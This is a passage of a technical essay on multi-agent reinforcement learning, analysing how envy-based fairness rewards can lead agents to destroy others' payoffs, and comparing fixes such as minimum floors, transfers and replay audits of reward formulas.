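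Their volunteer's dilemma contains a clear case of leveling down. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 2 points and the defector gets 5. If both defect, they get 1 each, the worst result in the game. An equality agent facing a defector receives a reward of 0.57 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it will give up one of its own points to destroy four of the other player's. When two equality agents played each other for 10,000 rounds, 40% of the runs ended in mutual defection, compared with 50% in the prisoner's dilemma and 48% in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

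Tennant and colleagues observe that these agents achieved their goal by bringing another agent down, but they attribute the poor results to incomplete learning. They report that with more training, equality agents slowly converged on full cooperation. This is easy to explain when the other player always cooperates, because only cooperation then produces equal payoffs. But two equality agents have no incentive to leave mutual defection, because it already earns the maximum reward. An agent trained on an equal mix of this reward and a reward for cooperating did cooperate throughout, presumably because the added reward made mutual cooperation score higher than mutual defection.

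Jiang and Lu designed their reward to avoid wasteful equality of this kind. Let uᵢ be agent i's average extrinsic reward so far and ū the average over the whole group. Agent i receives

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|),

where c is the largest reward available in one step and ε is 0.1. The numerator grows with the group's success, and the denominator grows as the agent moves away from the average in either direction.

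This works when comparing two equal splits. If A and B have 10 apples each, B's reward is 100/c, and if they have 4 each, it is 40/c. But if B has 4 and A has 10, B's reward is only 13.2/c, so B can triple its reward by destroying six of A's apples. An agent can also gain by harming someone poorer than itself. At ε = 0.1, an agent with between 55% and 100% of the average gains from any small fall in the average, whichever other agent bears the loss.

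Jiang and Lu prove that the reward leads to an efficient outcome when all agents follow optimal policies. If some of the resource were unused, the agents could divide it in proportion to their current shares. Each agent's ratio to the average would stay the same while the average rose, so every agent's reward would rise. But this argument compares joint policies, so it doesn't cover a single agent that can destroy payoffs on its own. Jiang and Lu also assume that one agent hardly affects the average. That is plausible for many agents sharing a processor, but in a group of five, a single 50-point fine lowers the average total by 10.

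Their trained agents used the resource 90% of the time in the game with one shared resource, and shared it far more evenly than inequity-averse agents, which used it 72% of the time. But none of the three games had an action whose only effect was to destroy. La Malfa and colleagues later tested the method in a berry-growing game where half the agents moved slowly. The method produced the smallest gap between slow and fast agents, but also the lowest rewards and the most inequality overall, because the agents ate the berries until they ran out.

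La Malfa and colleagues' own method has the same flaw, because it subtracts a penalty for the gap between two groups' average rewards, and that penalty shrinks when the better-off group does worse. They tested it in a simulated hospital that 300 patients enter each day, some with impaired mobility. The setting with the smallest gap treated about 69 patients a day, compared with 106 without the penalty. The drop looks like leveling down but could be due to chance differences between training runs, since agents without the penalty treated only 64 a day in another comparison in the same paper. A rival method that maximizes a welfare function treated about 240 a day, with a larger gap.

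Software that classifies people can have the same flaw. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines methods that make a classifier fair by equalizing some measure of performance across demographic groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible. In cancer screening, for example, a method that equalizes the share of true cases detected can close the gap partly by detecting fewer cancers in the better-served group, even when this doesn't help the other group.

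Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require the system to reach an acceptable level for every group but don't require the groups to be equal. The same idea can be applied to agents. If B's reward included a penalty for every point by which any agent's payoff fell short of a floor, B could reduce the penalty only by raising a payoff that was below the floor. Lowering a payoff that was above the floor would not increase B's reward, and pushing it below the floor would reduce B's reward.

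### Keeping the envy term and limiting the damage

A designer may want to keep the envy term because it produced policing in Harvest. In *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023) propose changing whom the agent compares itself with. They multiply every other agent's smoothed reward by an impact score between 0 and 1 before the agent compares it with its own. The agent estimates the score by predicting its current surroundings twice, once with the other agent's last action and once with that agent removed, and measuring the difference.

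With α above zero, this reward still breaks the condition, and it may direct envy at the wrong agents. Suppose B has 4 points in Cleanup, and a free rider and a cleaner each have 10. If the free rider's impact is 0.3 and the cleaner's is 0.9, B counts them as having 3 and 9 points, so it envies only the cleaner, by 5. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi say agents cleaning the river have the most impact, so a fine would penalize an agent the group needs.

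Their main results come from agents with guilt alone, so they avoid the problem. In Cleanup, the group earned 663 points with impact-weighted guilt, 432 with ordinary guilt and 484 with selfish agents. In Harvest, it earned 686, 495 and 622. The weighting seems to raise the scores of agents with guilt, although all three scores were nearly identical in Harvest under a second learning algorithm. Ordinary guilt did worse than selfishness in both games, which conflicts with the earlier evidence that it helps in Cleanup.

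A simpler change is to deduct more points from agents who harm others, but the deduction has to be very large. For two agents with α = 5, a fine of 50 against a target who is far ahead stops being worthwhile only when the shooter loses more than about 42 points. With smoothed rewards, at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the shooter must lose more than 49, nearly as much as the target. A deduction that large would also end useful policing. In the Harvest experiments with this fine, the shooter lost 1 point, so the effect of a larger deduction on trained agents is unknown.

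Replacing fines with transfers keeps the points within the group, but the result depends on who receives them. If the shooter does, it can use the beam to steal, so selfish agents will want the beam too. If the other agents share the points, and all of them are level with the shooter or ahead of it, the shooter's envy doesn't change, because its envy penalty depends on the sum of their leads and the transfer only moves points among them. The shooter still loses points by firing, so it has no reason to fire. Giving the points to agents poorer than the shooter would preserve its motive to fine richer agents without destroying any points, though the shooter would still fine agents that had done nothing wrong.

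Kim and Sycara also describe transfers by voluntary gift, in which agents that eat the apples pass part of their reward to those that clean. They object that the cleaners still get no apples themselves, and they did not compare gifts with fines.

A designer can check any reward formula for bad incentives before training. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) describes a way to do this for cooperative tasks. Urgun and Gungor replay each recorded simulator state twice, once with the agent acting and once with it standing still. They compare the two rewards and flag any action that raises the reward without helping the task. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, uses these measurements to rewrite the reward.

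In a cooking game, the audit found that the built-in reward gave 5 points for picking up a soup even if nobody could use it. Agents trained on that reward delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes, all worthless. Agents trained on the repaired reward averaged 87 points, compared with 37 when the same language model rewrote the reward without the measurements.

Urgun and Gungor did not test for leveling down, but their replay audit would catch an obvious case. When α = 5, β = 0.05 and A's smoothed reward is 5 points ahead of B's, firing the 1-for-50 beam raises B's reward by 21.8 in the first step. The audit could miss a weaker case. With α = 0.1, no guilt term and λ = 0.9, firing lowers B's reward by half a point in the first step but raises its discounted total by about 11 points, because the envy penalty stays lower for many steps. An audit of a smoothed reward therefore has to follow each replay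 for dozens of steps. A more direct check is to lower another agent's payoff in the formula, change nothing else, and see whether the reward rises.

The first fix tried in the cooking game, penalizing the useless actions, stopped the agents from serving bad soup, but they then served no good soup either. They began to cooperate only when the reward also gave both cooks credit for adding useful ingredients. Removing envy from a reward could have a similar result if nothing else in it teaches agents to cooperate.

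### What happens to cooperation without envy

The most serious objection to dropping the envy term is that guilt alone may do little to restrain selfish agents. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, one envious agent was enough to restrain four selfish ones, while guilt helped only slightly. An agent with guilt alone gains nothing directly from fining an overharvester, so it will do so only if it learns that the fine increases its later reward. Agents without guilt can also exploit it.

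Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent, whose reward is the sum of both payoffs, meets the no-gain condition, but a selfish opponent exploited it in every run of the prisoner's dilemma. Against a defector, cooperating gives the pair 1 + 4 = 5 points and defecting gives them 2 + 2 = 4, so the utilitarian agent keeps cooperating.

The best-tested reply is that agents that care about each other don't need policing. Wei and colleagues' pairs of agents kept the apples growing in Harvest, although the researchers acknowledge that these agents tend not to punish free riders. McKee and colleagues' most generous populations, those with a 90° target, also earned far more in Harvest than individualistic ones. But these results don't answer the worry about exploitation, because every agent in a group had the same kind of reward. Benevolence also doesn't always prevent firing, since Mohamed and colleagues'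 benevolent group of nine still ended far below zero.

Guilt protects an agent from exploitation better than pure benevolence does, because it stops when the agent falls behind. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a guilt-only agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4 − 3β by defecting, so it cooperates if β is above 1/3. Facing a defector, it gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so it defects. This is a calculation for a single round, not a training result. Tennant and colleagues did train an agent that paid a penalty for defecting against a cooperator, but its reward ignored its own payoff, so it had no motive to defend itself and selfish opponents exploited it too. They suggest mixing selfish and moral objectives as future work. Even if such a mix protects the agent, it may not protect a shared resource, because in Harvest an agent that stops cooperating strips the orchard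 faster.

A designer could also tie punishment to conduct instead of income, for example by giving an agent a fixed bonus for fining anyone that has just eaten the last apple in a patch. The bonus doesn't depend on how much the target loses, so the reward meets the condition, and the fine could be small. The designer would have to define the offense correctly, and agents might learn to collect the bonus in unintended ways, such as leaving a single apple as bait. Tennant and colleagues leave open how agents would behave under a norm of punishing defectors, and none of the Harvest experiments rewarded fines this way.

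In principle, an agent that cares about the group's total return would punish without any bonus, whenever a fine saved more apples than the points it took from the group. The 1-for-50 fine takes 51 points in total, so it would have to save more than 51 apples. This is hard to learn because the saved apples appear much later, whereas envy gives an early signal. With a fine of 5 points, the threshold would drop to 6 apples, which should make the benefit easier to learn.

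A smaller fine would also limit the damage if the designer kept one envious agent as an enforcer. With α = 5 in a group of five, the break-even damage ratio is 4.8 for an agent tied with everyone except a distant leader, so the agent would still have a motive to fire if each hit took 1 point from it and 5 from the leader. The group would lose 6 points per hit instead of 51. The experiment with a single envious agent used only the 50-point fine, so it doesn't show whether a 5-point fine would make selfish agents leave apples on the trees.
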